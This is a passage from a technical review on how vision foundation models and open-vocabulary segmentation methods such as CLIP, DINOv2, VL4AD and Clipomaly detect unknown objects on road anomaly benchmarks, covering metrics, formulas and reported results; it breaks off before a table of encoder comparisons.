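# Vision foundation models and open-vocabulary methods on road anomaly benchmarks

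## Road anomalies, pretrained vision models and three meanings of unknown

A road anomaly is an object in a driving scene, such as a cow or a lost tire, that belongs to none of the classes a segmentation model learned to label. Researchers use a handful of public benchmarks to test whether camera systems can mark such objects. Most of these benchmarks are small sets of photographs with the anomalies outlined by hand. Since 2023, researchers have applied foundation models to the task. These models are pretrained on very large, general collections of images, sometimes with text, and then reused for many purposes. The benchmarks define an object as unknown if it falls outside the labels of a street-scene dataset. But a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images has almost certainly been trained on images of cows, so it is not obvious in what sense a cow is unknown to it.

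### Fixed classes

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In driving research, the classes usually come from Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes from 50 cities, most of them German. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) defined 30 classes and finely labelled 5,000 images, spending more than an hour and a half on each. They dropped classes that were too rare, which left 19 for evaluation, including road, building, person and car. Annotators used a "void" label where they were unsure, and both training and evaluation ignore void pixels. Most work on road anomalies uses the 19 classes as its known classes.

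For each pixel, a segmentation network computes one number per known class, f₁ to f₁₉. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(f_c) / [exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f₁₉)]

The model assigns each pixel the class with the largest probability. Because the 19 probabilities always add up to 1 and the formula has no term for "none of these", the model has to assign each pixel of a cow to one of the known classes.

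The formula also discards information that might have revealed the cow, because it uses only the differences between the 19 numbers. If one class leads each of the other 18 by 6 points, its probability is about 96%, whether the numbers are 20 and 14 (strong evidence) or 1 and −5 (weak evidence). An unfamiliar object can therefore get a confident label. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a street scene in which a leading network of the time labelled a tiger "person" with high confidence.

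Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, used this failure to detect anomalies. A second network redraws the photograph from the predicted labels, and a third detects meaningful differences between the two images. If a cow is labelled "person", for example, the redrawn region looks quite unlike a cow.

Every method outputs an anomaly score, a number for each pixel or region that should be higher where the object is unknown. The simplest score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. For the 96% pixel above, the score is 0.04, so the pixel looks normal.

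### The test sets

RoadAnomaly, from the same paper by Lis and colleagues, has 60 web images of animals, rocks, lost tires, trash cans and construction equipment on or near roads. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of street-scene datasets, counts seven main categories of object in it, which the labels merge into one. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) left RoadAnomaly out of their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, because its camera heights and viewpoints differ from those in Cityscapes and can make the driving scenes unrealistic.

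*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) extended that collection into a benchmark, usually shortened to SMIYC, with hidden labels and a public leaderboard. Its anomaly track contains 100 web images with 26 types of object, which can appear anywhere in the image and fill between 0.5% and 40% of it. Its obstacle track contains 327 photographs of roads in Switzerland and Germany, some taken at night or in snow. The researchers placed 31 types of object on these roads, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Only the road surface is scored on this track, and the average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image, compared with 4.12% for the average object on the anomaly track.

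On the anomaly track, anything that fits the definition of one of the 19 Cityscapes classes is normal, and an object that clearly fits none is an anomaly. Mountains, street lights and other things of no interest in a street scene are labelled void and not counted. Chan and colleagues concede that the boundary between classes is fuzzy, for instance between a car, a van and a rickshaw. They added the obstacle track partly for that reason, since the task there is only to determine whether anything is lying on the road.

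Fishyscapes Lost and Found is based on *Lost and Found* (2016), a dataset of more than 2,000 stereo frames of lost cargo and other objects on real roads. The original labels covered only the objects and a coarse road area, and they counted children and bicycles as hazards although both fall within Cityscapes classes. Blum and colleagues removed the sequences with children or bicycles and relabelled the rest, which gave 100 public validation images and 275 test images. The recording set-up is the same as for Cityscapes, so camera differences have little effect. The locations are different, mostly small residential streets, industrial areas and parking lots, and the objects are usually very small.

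None of these sets is large. Chan and colleagues themselves warn that their benchmark cannot certify a system as fit for real roads.

### Average precision and FPR95

To turn anomaly scores into a decision, one picks a threshold and flags every pixel above it. Two quantities describe the result:

precision = flagged anomalous pixels / all flagged pixels

recall = flagged anomalous pixels / all anomalous pixels

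Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually reduces precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the precision-recall curve over all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing one, and higher is better. FPR95 is the share of normal pixels that the detector wrongly flags at the threshold where recall reaches 95%, so lower is better. Blum and colleagues chose AP because anomalous pixels are rare, and added FPR95 because false alarms at high recall matter for safety.

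A detector with a low FPR95 can still raise many false alarms. In an image of 1,000,000 pixels, 10,000 of them anomalous, a detector with 95% recall finds 9,500 of the anomalous pixels. If its false positive rate is 5%, it also flags 49,500 of the 990,000 normal pixels, so its precision is 9,500/59,000, or about 16%. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false positive rate below 1%.

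The same arithmetic makes scores hard to compare between test sets. On the anomaly track, 13.83% of all pixels are anomalous and 82.17% are normal (the rest are void). On the obstacle track, the shares are 0.12% and 39.08%. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would have a precision of about 76% on the anomaly track and between 5% and 6% on the obstacle track. Random scores would give an AP of roughly 14% and 0.3%, respectively.

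In the first published results, Chan and colleagues used the simple softmax score and measured an AP of 28.0 and an FPR95 of 72.0 on the anomaly track, and an AP of 15.7 and an FPR95 of 16.6 on the obstacle track. The obstacle-track AP is about fifty times what chance would give, while the higher anomaly-track AP is only about twice chance.

Their best baseline reached an AP of 85.5 on the anomaly track and 85.1 on the obstacle track in 2021, before researchers began applying foundation models to the task. It retrains the segmentation network to spread its probabilities evenly on pictures of objects outside the known classes. Training with such pictures is called outlier supervision, and it makes it harder to credit later gains to pretraining. The best obstacle-track AP that Shoeb and colleagues list in 2025 is 95.12, which RbA achieved with an FPR95 of 0.08. RbA also uses outlier supervision.

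A method can score well on pixel metrics and still miss many objects. AP and FPR95 pool the pixels of all test images, so an object that fills 40% of its image weighs as much as eighty objects that fill 0.5% each. SMIYC therefore also counts connected anomalous regions, regardless of their size. The baseline with the AP of 85.5 missed 115 of the 262 regions on the anomaly track when a hit required an overlap score above 0.5 between the predicted and true areas.

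### CLIP, DINOv2 and Segment Anything

Much of the later work builds on three pretrained models. They differ in their training data and outputs, and for anomaly detection the type of output matters at least as much as the amount of training data.

To train CLIP, an image-text model, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover as many visual concepts as possible, they searched for text containing any of 500,000 queries and took up to 20,000 pairs per query. They started the query list with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, then added frequent word pairs, the titles of frequently searched articles and entries from WordNet, a lexical database.

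Training teaches two networks to match images with their texts. The image encoder turns each image into a vector, the text encoder does the same for each text, and the similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Each batch holds 32,768 image-text pairs. Training raises the similarity of these true pairs and lowers that of the more than one billion false pairings in the batch. The loss combines two classification tasks, which are finding the right text in the batch for each image and the right image for each text.

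After training, a user can make a classifier from words alone. The text encoder turns "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a car" into vectors, and the image gets the label whose vector is closest to the image's own. In its basic form, CLIP produces one vector for a whole image and does not label pixels, so segmentation methods have to add that ability.

DINOv2 uses no text at all. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images by self-supervision, in which the training signal comes from the images themselves. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, process different crops of the same photograph. Each produces a probability distribution over a large set of learned prototypes, and the student's weights change so that its distribution moves towards the teacher's:

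loss = −Σ p_teacher · log p_student

A second loss of the same form applies to patches. Some patches of the student's image are masked, and the student has to use the surrounding patches to match the teacher's output for the masked ones. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher has no training signal of its own. This training produces a backbone, the part of a vision network that turns an image into features. The backbone outputs one feature vector for the image and one for each patch of 14 by 14 pixels. Patches that show similar things tend to get similar vectors, but the vectors are not labeled with what they show.

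The 142 million images are less general than one might expect from a collection of that size. Oquab and colleagues started from 1.2 billion web images and kept those that resembled images in existing research datasets. The final collection includes 1.4 million street-level photographs from the Mapillary platform, a million web images retrieved for their similarity to Cityscapes, and another million for their similarity to KITTI, a second driving dataset. Street scenes were thus a deliberate part of the pretraining, so a good result on a road benchmark is partly due to them as well as to the breadth of the data.

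*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the successor to DINOv2 in August 2025. Its training data combine 1,689 million images, selected from about 17 billion public Instagram images, with research datasets that again include Mapillary's street images. The largest model has 6.7 billion parameters, up from 1.1 billion in DINOv2, and is intended as a frozen backbone, meaning that its weights stay fixed when it is used for a new task. In long training runs, the patch features, which matter directly for segmentation, became noisier even as whole-image classification improved. *DINOv3* addresses this with a new loss that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in the same model earlier in training.

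In *Segment Anything*, Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues (2023) trained a model, SAM, to return a mask for any prompt. A mask is the set of pixels that make up an object or part of one, and a prompt is normally a point, a box or a rough mask. A point on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns up to three masks, each with an estimate of its quality.

No dataset with this many masks existed, so the researchers used SAM to help produce one in three stages. First, annotators clicked on objects and SAM drew the outlines, which gave 4.3 million masks. Then SAM filled in the masks it was confident of and annotators added the objects it had missed, which gave another 5.9 million. In the last stage, SAM generated masks without annotators. Prompted with a grid of 32 by 32 points on each of 11 million images, it produced 1.1 billion masks, about 100 per image.

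Kirillov and colleagues asked annotators to outline things they could name or describe, but did not collect the names. SAM can therefore outline a cow, the cow's head and a patch of asphalt equally well, but its output does not mark the cow as an anomaly. A detector built on SAM needs a second source of information to decide which masks are anomalies.

### What "unknown" can mean

With these models in play, the word "unknown" has at least three meanings, and papers do not always say which one they intend.

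In the benchmarks' own sense, an object is unknown if it belongs to none of the 19 Cityscapes driving classes, whichever detector is being tested.

An open-vocabulary model labels pixels or regions with classes that the user supplies as a list of words when the model runs, and an object can lie outside this query list. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the finite list brings back the old assumption of a closed set of classes. The model compares the image with each word and picks the most similar one, so an object whose word is missing gets some other label, much as the cow was assigned to a known class under softmax. Miller and colleagues therefore define an unknown object as one that is absent from the query list, whereas the older definition referred to the training set. Under their definition, a cow stops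 being unknown once the user adds "cow" to the list, even though the model has not changed. DINOv2 and SAM in its usual form have no query list, so the definition applies to them only when a method pairs them with a text model.

Finally, an object can lie outside the pretraining data. This is a matter of degree, since a model may have been trained on ten pictures of an object or ten million. It is also hard for outsiders to check. For example, OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights, but not the 400 million image-text pairs it was trained on.

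A cow, a caravan and an imaginary object of which no photograph exists on the web come out differently:

| Object | Outside the 19 driving classes? | Outside the query list? | Outside the pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | Yes | Only if nobody listed it | No |
| Caravan | Yes, by a technicality | Depends on the list and the wording | Almost certainly not |
| Object absent from the web | Yes | Yes, unless a general phrase fits it | Yes |

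The cow is the easy case because Blum and colleagues list it among the classes that do not occur in Cityscapes, while the word "cow" is surely common enough in Wikipedia to have been one of the search terms used to collect CLIP's training data.

The caravan is a harder case. Cordts and colleagues annotated it as one of 30 classes but dropped it as too rare. A network trained on the 19 classes may therefore have processed images containing caravans, while the training loss ignored those pixels. With a query list, the result depends on the wording. If the list includes "truck" and "car" but not "caravan", the model would probably label the object as one of the two. Many Americans would also call it a camper or a travel trailer.

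An example of the third case is a home-made farm machine that has fallen off a flatbed. No image of it exists online, and it has no settled name. But its sheet metal, bolts and wheels are all common in web images, and its features may still differ sharply from those of the asphalt around it. Absence from the pretraining data therefore does not by itself mean that a detector will miss an object. The SMIYC anomaly track cannot test this, because its images come from the web.

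### Three views of the evidence

One view is that broad pretraining largely removes the unknown-object problem, because most unexpected objects on roads fall outside the 19 driving classes but are well represented in web-scale data. If that is right, detectors with broader pretraining should find most benchmark anomalies with few errors, even without special training on outliers.

A second view holds that pretraining shifts the problem to objects whose names are missing from the query list and to objects that are rare in web images. If so, detectors should fail more often on these objects, and one that does well on cows and caravans could still do badly on an unusual object that has fallen off a truck.

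According to the third view, the main remaining failures have other causes, such as the small size of a distant object, poor light, or a harmless patch of road that looks unusual. A detector would miss a cardboard box eighty meters ahead that it easily detects up close, and adding more words or web images would help little.

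## The case that image-text models already cover the unknown objects

The view that broad pretraining largely removes the unknown-object problem is most plausible for image-text models such as CLIP. CLIP's training data almost certainly include many captioned cows and caravans, so its features should place a cow close to the word "cow" and further from "road", "car" and "vegetation". The detector only has to check that a region matches none of the 19 driving classes, so it doesn't need the word "cow".

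Using an image-text model would also save the work of outlier supervision, which requires collecting and outlining example objects and then retraining the network. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2024) argue in *VL4AD* that a detector trained this way is likely to fail on objects unlike the examples. They expect CLIP to do better because its training images cover far more concepts than ImageNet, the labelled collection on which researchers often pretrain vision-only networks. ImageNet has 1,000 to about 22,000 classes, depending on the version.

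### Matching whole images against the known words

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, tested the idea on whole images. Like the road benchmarks, they define "unknown" by the classes of the task and not by the pretraining data. As in ordinary classification with CLIP, they computed the cosine similarity s_k between the image and a phrase for each known class. The largest softmax value then serves as the score:

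S = max over k of exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

A low S marks the image as unknown. The temperature τ controls how strongly the softmax magnifies differences between the similarities.

The softmax score of an ordinary segmentation network did badly on the SMIYC anomaly track. Ming and colleagues explain that softmax works with CLIP because CLIP is trained differently. A classifier with fixed labels learns to score one class far above the others, and it often does so for unfamiliar inputs too. CLIP has no fixed labels and learns to match images with free text. When an image belongs to a known class, the phrase for that class stands out, but when it belongs to none, its similarities to the known phrases are nearly equal.

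Suppose there are 19 classes and τ is 0.01. A patch of road might have a similarity of 0.30 to "road" and 0.20 to each of the other words, which gives a score above 0.99. If a cow has a similarity of 0.22 to its best match and 0.20 to the rest, its score is only 0.29. The argument depends on that gap being small, because a caravan with a similarity of 0.29 to "truck" and 0.20 to the rest would also score above 0.99.

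With ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes, this method reached an average AUROC of 91.49% without any training on the task. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen known image scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one. The task was much easier with fewer known classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images, the detector wrongly accepted 0.33% of the unknown images with 10 known classes and 32.58% with 100. Driving research uses 19 classes, which is closer to the easier 10-class case.

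Researchers had begun to use CLIP on road objects by then, though in supporting roles. In *Multimodal Detection of Unknown Objects on Roads for Autonomous Driving*, Bogdoll, Eisen and colleagues (2022) used lidar to find objects on the road and discarded those that a 3D detector recognised. CLIP compared a camera crop of each remaining object with 16 everyday classes, and the system flagged the object if no class reached a probability of 0.25. Their dataset had no labels for anomalies, so they could only show examples. The system flagged a dumpster but missed a big box because CLIP classified it as a truck.

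*Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used RbA, a vision-only detector, to find objects and CLIP to search them with words such as "dog". The search had an average precision of 52.44 and 58.83 on two sets of real videos and 37.48 on a synthetic set. Searching crops of the objects worked much better than searching whole frames, since an obstacle usually fills only a small part of the frame. CLIP's features thus contain useful information about unusual road objects, but in both systems another component had to find the object first.

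### Scoring pixels by their best known word

Zhong and colleagues applied the idea to pixels in September 2024. Their detector, VL4AD, builds on FC-CLIP, an open-vocabulary segmentation model with a frozen CLIP image encoder. The encoder is a large convolutional network pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion image-text pairs. A decoder called Mask2Former turns the encoder's features into masks. It has 250 learned vectors, each of which produces a soft mask and a feature vector v_i describing the masked region. The mask value s_i(x), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly pixel x belongs to mask i.

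CLIP's text encoder turns each known class name into a vector t_k. The class scores of a mask are a softmax over cosine similarities, as in the whole-image method:

c_i(k) = exp[cos(v_i, t_k)/T] / Σ_j exp[cos(v_i, t_j)/T]

Here the temperature T is a number that the network learns. The anomaly score of a pixel adds up the evidence for each class over all masks, takes the best class and reverses the sign:

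u(x) = −max over k of Σ_i s_i(x) · c_i(k)

If a road pixel lies fully inside one mask whose score for "road" is 0.99, its anomaly score is −0.99. A cow pixel in a mask whose highest class score is 0.29 gets −0.29, which is higher and therefore more anomalous. A pixel that no mask covers gets a score near 0, the highest possible value.

VL4AD computes its class scores from two softmaxes. One uses features that the decoder has processed, and the other uses the frozen encoder's raw features, averaged over the mask. VL4AD raises the two results to the powers 0.6 and 0.4, then multiplies them.

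Two further changes concern the class names. People who write captions seldom call a tree "vegetation", so a single official name may match the pixels of that class poorly. VL4AD therefore gives each class several names and uses the one with the highest similarity. For vegetation, these are "vegetation", "tree", "trees", "palm tree" and "bushes". Without the merging step described below, the added names raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 72.3 to 86.1. Both runs had the same unknown objects, so the gain came from describing the known classes better.

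The other change addresses false alarms at the borders between known classes. At a curb, the road and sidewalk masks may each have a value of 0.5, so neither class scores above 0.5 and an ordinary curb looks like an anomaly. Zhong and colleagues merged the 19 classes into static background, moving objects and humans. Road and sidewalk both belong to static background, so their mask values add up to 1. Merging happens only at test time and requires no retraining. It reduced FPR95 from 14.4 to 6.4 on RoadAnomaly and from 9.8 to 3.9 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found.

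The version that merges everything into a single class uses a sigmoid instead of a softmax, because a softmax over one class always returns 1, while a sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This detector measures little more than how well a region matches any known word. It still reached an AP of 88.3 on RoadAnomaly and 76.1 on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, which is good evidence for the basic argument.

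### How well the known words work

The main version uses three merged classes, and no names of anomalies. It scored as follows against FC-CLIP without modifications:

| Detector | RoadAnomaly AP | RoadAnomaly FPR95 | Lost and Found AP | Lost and Found FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-CLIP | 75.9 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 89.0 |
| VL4AD | 88.9 | 6.4 | 73.7 | 3.9 |

VL4AD's results are strong for a detector that never trains on examples marked as anomalies. Zhong and colleagues report that, at a threshold that catches 90% of the anomalous pixels in RoadAnomaly, it wrongly flags about 2% of the pixels in Cityscapes images of ordinary streets. The text vectors can be computed in advance, and the system runs only about 5% slower than a comparable vision-only system.

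The FC-CLIP row suggests that familiarity with objects such as cows from web-scale pretraining is not enough. FC-CLIP also has a frozen encoder with this pretraining, yet it flags most normal pixels before it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. The detector also has to recognise ordinary roads, walls and trees with confidence, and VL4AD needs training on Cityscapes to do that. When Zhong and colleagues took the class scores from the frozen encoder's raw features alone, FPR95 on RoadAnomaly rose to 33.6. Using only the decoder's features gave 14.0.

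Zhao, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation*, found a similar effect on ordinary segmentation, where training on the right kind of scene mattered more than training on many kinds of object. They trained CAT-Seg, another open-vocabulary model built on CLIP, on different datasets and tested it on driving scenes with 19 classes. It scored 31.6 after training on 171 general classes and 49.3 after training on only seven classes from Cityscapes.

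Two details of the set-up make VL4AD's results look a little better than they would on truly new objects. Before the Cityscapes training, the decoder trained on COCO, a general dataset that includes outlined cows, zebras and bears. It learned these as named classes rather than anomalies, so this is not outlier supervision in the usual sense, but it does mean that the decoder's knowledge of animals did not come only from captions. Zhong and colleagues also drew on experience with the test set when choosing words. They noticed that "rider" matched some of the animals in RoadAnomaly and replaced it with "motorcyclist", "bicyclist" and similar terms. Someone preparing a detector for unknown objects would not know which words to avoid.

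The scores also vary a great deal by type of object. Zhong and colleagues selected the RoadAnomaly images that contain a given type and measured the detector on each subset:

| Images containing | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 94.8 | 3.6 |
| Boulders | 89.0 | 14.7 |
| Cardboard | 82.7 | 10.8 |
| Cones | 62.6 | 9.1 |
| Tires | 7.4 | 67.2 |

Some of these subsets must be very small, and AP is hard to compare between them because the objects fill different shares of the pixels. But FPR95 is also poor for tires. Tires are common in web images, so a gap in the pretraining data probably isn't the cause. More likely, a tire matches a known word too well because it resembles things photographed with tires, such as cars and motorcycles.

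The same thing happened with caravans on the SMIYC anomaly track, where VL4AD had an AP of 82.5 but an FPR95 of 82.4. Zhong and colleagues looked through the images and found that the model had classified caravans as trucks, which affected about 10% of the predictions. Such errors can raise FPR95 sharply, because if more than 5% of the anomalous pixels look like a known class, a detector can only reach 95% recall by lowering its threshold until it also flags most of the normal scene. Adding "caravan" to the query list largely fixed the problem, but this requires someone to anticipate the object.

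CLIP's features distinguish caravans from trucks once both words are available, as the argument assumes. But VL4AD without extra words still misses the caravan, because it measures only the distance to the known classes and a caravan is close to one of them. Broad pretraining helps most with objects unlike all 19 known classes. These include most animals, and animals appear in half of the images in RoadAnomaly.

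### Finding a name for the unknown region

If the problem is a missing word, a system could try to supply it automatically. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues built such a detector, Clipomaly, in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (December 2025). They present it as the first CLIP-based method of its kind for driving, although VL4AD preceded it by more than a year.

Clipomaly starts with a CLIP model fine-tuned on Cityscapes. It computes the similarity between each pixel's features and the 19 class names, turns the similarities into probabilities p_k with a softmax, and measures their entropy:

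H(x) = −Σ_k p_k(x) · log p_k(x)

Entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log 19, if all classes are equally likely. High entropy therefore suggests that a region matches no known word in particular. VL4AD uses only the best class, whereas entropy uses all 19.

The resulting map is noisy, so Clipomaly rescales the entropy to run from 0 to 1 within each image and applies graph cut, an older segmentation technique, to get a connected region. The 10% of pixels with the lowest entropy serve as fixed examples of known content, and the 10% with the highest as fixed examples of unknown content. Graph cut then labels each remaining pixel as known or unknown, and avoids placing the border between neighbouring pixels that look alike.

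Because the rescaling and the two groups of 10% apply to every image, even an empty street gets an unknown region, which the later steps have to correct. This starting region is also far too large for the small objects in the SMIYC obstacle track, for which Reichard and colleagues report no results.

Next, the system needs candidate names, which can come from the Recognize Anything Model, a separate network that lists the things visible in a photograph. The lighter alternative is a large dictionary, such as WordNet. CLIP compares the whole image with every word in it and keeps the few that fit best.

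Clipomaly adds each candidate name in turn to the 19 known names and checks which pixels receive it. It scores each name by the overlap between those pixels and the unknown region, measured as intersection divided by union, and keeps the best one. CAT-Seg then labels the image again with all 20 names. Pixels that get the new name count as anomalous, and all others count as known.

Reichard and colleagues found the tagging network's suggestions good enough to skip the comparison with the graph-cut region, so they ranked each suggested name by its average similarity within the pixels assigned to it. Much of the success of Clipomaly's best version therefore comes from a second large model that already recognises the object.

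| Test set | Source of names | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | Tagging network | 84.7 | 14.9 |
| RoadAnomaly | WordNet | 76.5 | 27.4 |
| SMIYC anomaly track | Tagging network | 92.23 | 8.78 |

On RoadAnomaly, the version with the tagging network had the highest AP of the detectors that Reichard and colleagues compared, none of which trains on outlier images. The comparison omits VL4AD, which had scored higher on both measures. On the anomaly track, five detectors without open-vocabulary labels had a higher AP than the tagging version. But its result is much more balanced than VL4AD's 82.5 and 82.4, and a method that supplies its own words is less prone to the caravan problem.

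Reichard and colleagues labelled the anomalies in RoadAnomaly by hand and compared the names with these labels using Sentence-BERT, a text model that measures how close two phrases are in meaning. The similarity was 0.69 with the tagging network and 0.44 with WordNet. The WordNet figure is lower partly because some names were more precise than the labels, such as "Indian elephant" for an animal labelled "elephant", a difference that would not matter for planning. The extra names also have little effect on ordinary segmentation. On Cityscapes, the overlap with the true labels, averaged over classes, fell from 69.8 to 69.6.

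The FPR95 of 14.9 on RoadAnomaly is worse than that of several vision-only detectors. Reichard and colleagues argue that false positives are less critical in their system because a wrongly flagged pixel still gets a meaningful label. This argument has some merit. If the system labels part of a wet road "puddle", a benchmark counts an error, but a planner that can handle puddles could drive on. An ordinary detector would output only a high anomaly score for the same pixels.

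But the version with the best results adds only one name per image. If the image contains a cow and the detector also flags a shadow, the shadow gets the name "cow" too. This meaningful but wrong label might be worse for a planner than "unknown", since a cow in the lane is a reason to brake. Another version of Clipomaly can add several names, and Reichard and colleagues report "fox" and "puddle" among its false positives, of which "fox" is presumably the more serious.

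The naming scores compare names with the labels of real anomalies, so they don't show whether the argument holds for false positives. Supporting it would require collecting the false positives, looking at their names and counting how many would change what the car does. Nobody has reported such a test for Clipomaly, so for now it seems safer to treat its false positives like those of any other method.

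### CLIP as one component of a larger detector

Other recent detectors rely less on CLIP's coverage of unusual objects. They use CLIP to describe the known classes better, vary the training examples or check another network's output.

He, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* that vision-only detectors often flag clouds or oddly coloured trees as anomalies. Their method, VL-Anomaly, extends Mask2Anomaly, an existing vision-only detector that outputs masks. During training, an added module pulls each pixel's features towards CLIP's text vector for the correct class and away from the vectors of the other 18 classes. A second loss does the same for whole masks. Each class name is preceded by 16 learned vectors instead of fixed text.

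At test time, VL-Anomaly combines three scores for each known class k:

A(x) = 1 − max over k of [0.7 · S_conf,k(x) + 0.2 · S_text,k(x) + 0.1 · S_img,k]

S_conf is the segmentation network's own confidence, S_text is the similarity between the adapted pixel features and the class text, and S_img is the similarity between the whole image and the class text, computed by frozen CLIP. S_img has the same value at every pixel, so it cannot locate anything and can only make a class more or less plausible for the image as a whole. He and colleagues set the three weights by hand after trying several datasets, and they acknowledge this as a limitation.

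Mask2Anomaly and VL-Anomaly both train on outlier images made from COCO, so differences between their results should reflect the text component that VL-Anomaly adds. On the SMIYC anomaly track, VL-Anomaly raised AP from 88.7 to 95.1 and cut FPR95 from 14.6 to 3.5. On RoadAnomaly, the results barely changed, with AP going from 79.7 to 79.2 and FPR95 from 13.2 to 12.9. If the main benefit were CLIP's wide knowledge of objects, VL-Anomaly would probably have improved on RoadAnomaly too, because that set contains so many animals.

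The largest reported gain in AP is on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, from 46.0 to 69.5, although FPR95 worsened from 4.4 to 8.4. The AP gain may not be real. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, list Mask2Anomaly with an AP of 69.41 and an FPR95 of 9.46 on the dataset's validation images, which is close to VL-Anomaly's results. The lower baseline may come from the hidden test images, in which case He and colleagues compared results from two different sets.

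In *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation*, Song and Lee (2025) use CLIP's text encoder to represent unknown objects as well as known classes. They sample 10,000 words from WordNet, keep those far enough from the known classes in CLIP's text space, and sort them into 50 groups by distance. They then train one prompt vector per group. A Mask2Former decoder receives these vectors along with the known class names, so it has something to match an unfamiliar object with. Because the selection favours distant words, it may well leave out those hardest to tell from a known class, such as "caravan".

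The image encoder also comes from CLIP. Song and Lee let its weights change, but penalise the network if its overall description of an image moves away from the one the frozen original gives. They paste objects from COCO into Cityscapes images as example anomalies. In half of the training steps, they add random noise to these objects' features so that the detector learns from more variation than COCO offers.

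The method reached an AP of 81.62 and an FPR95 of 8.02 on RoadAnomaly, and 93.89 and 1.13 on the SMIYC anomaly track. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP was 69.73, but FPR95 was 15.04, far above VL4AD's 3.9. When Song and Lee tested the parts of their method separately, the CLIP-based network alone had an AP of 92.15, adding the word groups raised it to 98.95, and adding the noise raised it to 99.28. These figures match their results for Fishyscapes Static, a synthetic set with objects pasted into Cityscapes images. Since the training images were made in much the same way, the test gives little evidence of how the word groups help with real objects.

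In July 2026, Yan and Elger published a filter that needs no training. It works on top of Maskomaly, a method that derives anomaly scores from the masks of a frozen Mask2Former network. They noticed that one of these masks always covers the road. They trace the outline of that mask, fill it in, and subtract the original mask. This leaves only the holes in the mask, which may be lost boxes or simply cars.

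The filter then uses CLIP to compare the image patch at each hole with 19 phrases such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If one of them gets a probability above 0.8, the filter treats the patch as normal; otherwise it sets the anomaly score to 0.99. This is much stricter than the rule of Bogdoll and colleagues, who accepted an object as normal at a probability of 0.25. If CLIP labels a box as a truck with a probability of 0.5, their system would accept it as normal, but the newer filter flags it.

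On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, the filter raised Maskomaly's AP from 17.20 to 67.41 and reduced FPR95 from 35.72 to 11.20. On RoadAnomaly, AP rose only from 73.19 to 75.28, and on the ten validation images of the SMIYC anomaly track it fell from 94.13 to 92.83. This makes sense because the objects in Lost and Found are small and lie on the road, while the animals and vehicles in the other two sets often stand beside the road or extend past its edge, where they leave no hole.

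Yan and Elger did not test the road outline without CLIP, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to CLIP. They also added general phrases, such as "an unexpected object on the road", to the 19 for known classes. The extra phrases take probability away from the known classes, so CLIP clears fewer patches as normal. AP rose further on Lost and Found, to 75.01, but by only 0.28 points on RoadAnomaly. The wording matters for objects that the road outline has already found, but CLIP cannot recover an object that leaves no hole in the outline. *LARAD*, a 2026 paper on road layout, makes the related objection that CLIP-based detectors have no explicit model of where objects belong in a scene.

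## The case that general visual features separate unknown objects without naming them

A detector can also work without text. VL4AD missed caravans because CLIP places them close to the word "truck". A purely visual detector instead compares a caravan with the trucks in its training images. It doesn't have to name unknown objects, but it needs features that separate them from roads, cars and buildings.

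If such features exist, they could also cover objects that no query list is likely to include, such as a home-made farm machine with no common name. DINOv2 is a natural candidate because it is trained without text or labels.

A rare but normal surface, such as wet cobblestones, may have features far from any in the training images and cause a false alarm. The detector may also miss an anomaly whose features are close to those of a known class. Researchers have scored visual features by distance, with a decision model for each class, and with likelihood ratios.

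### Distance to stored features

The simplest approach is to store features of the known classes and measure how far each new patch is from them. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, showed that this can work on road scenes. Their method, cDNP, runs a segmentation network on its own Cityscapes training images and keeps 100,000 of the resulting feature vectors. For a test patch x, it finds the k nearest stored vectors and averages their distances:

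s_N(x) = [d₁(x) + … + d_k(x)] / k

The default k is 3. If a road patch's nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 1 and 2.5, its score is 1.5. A cow patch with neighbours at 8, 9 and 10 scores 9.

cDNP adds a second score, which it computes from the network's 19 class outputs:

s_P(x) = −log Σ_c exp(f_c(x))

This score is high when all 19 outputs are low, so it keeps the difference between strong and weak evidence, which softmax discards. cDNP rescales both scores by their range on the training images and adds them.

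Galesso and colleagues compared four encoders on RoadAnomaly. Two are convolutional networks, and two are transformers, which let every patch exchange information with all the others. The table gives the AP of each score:

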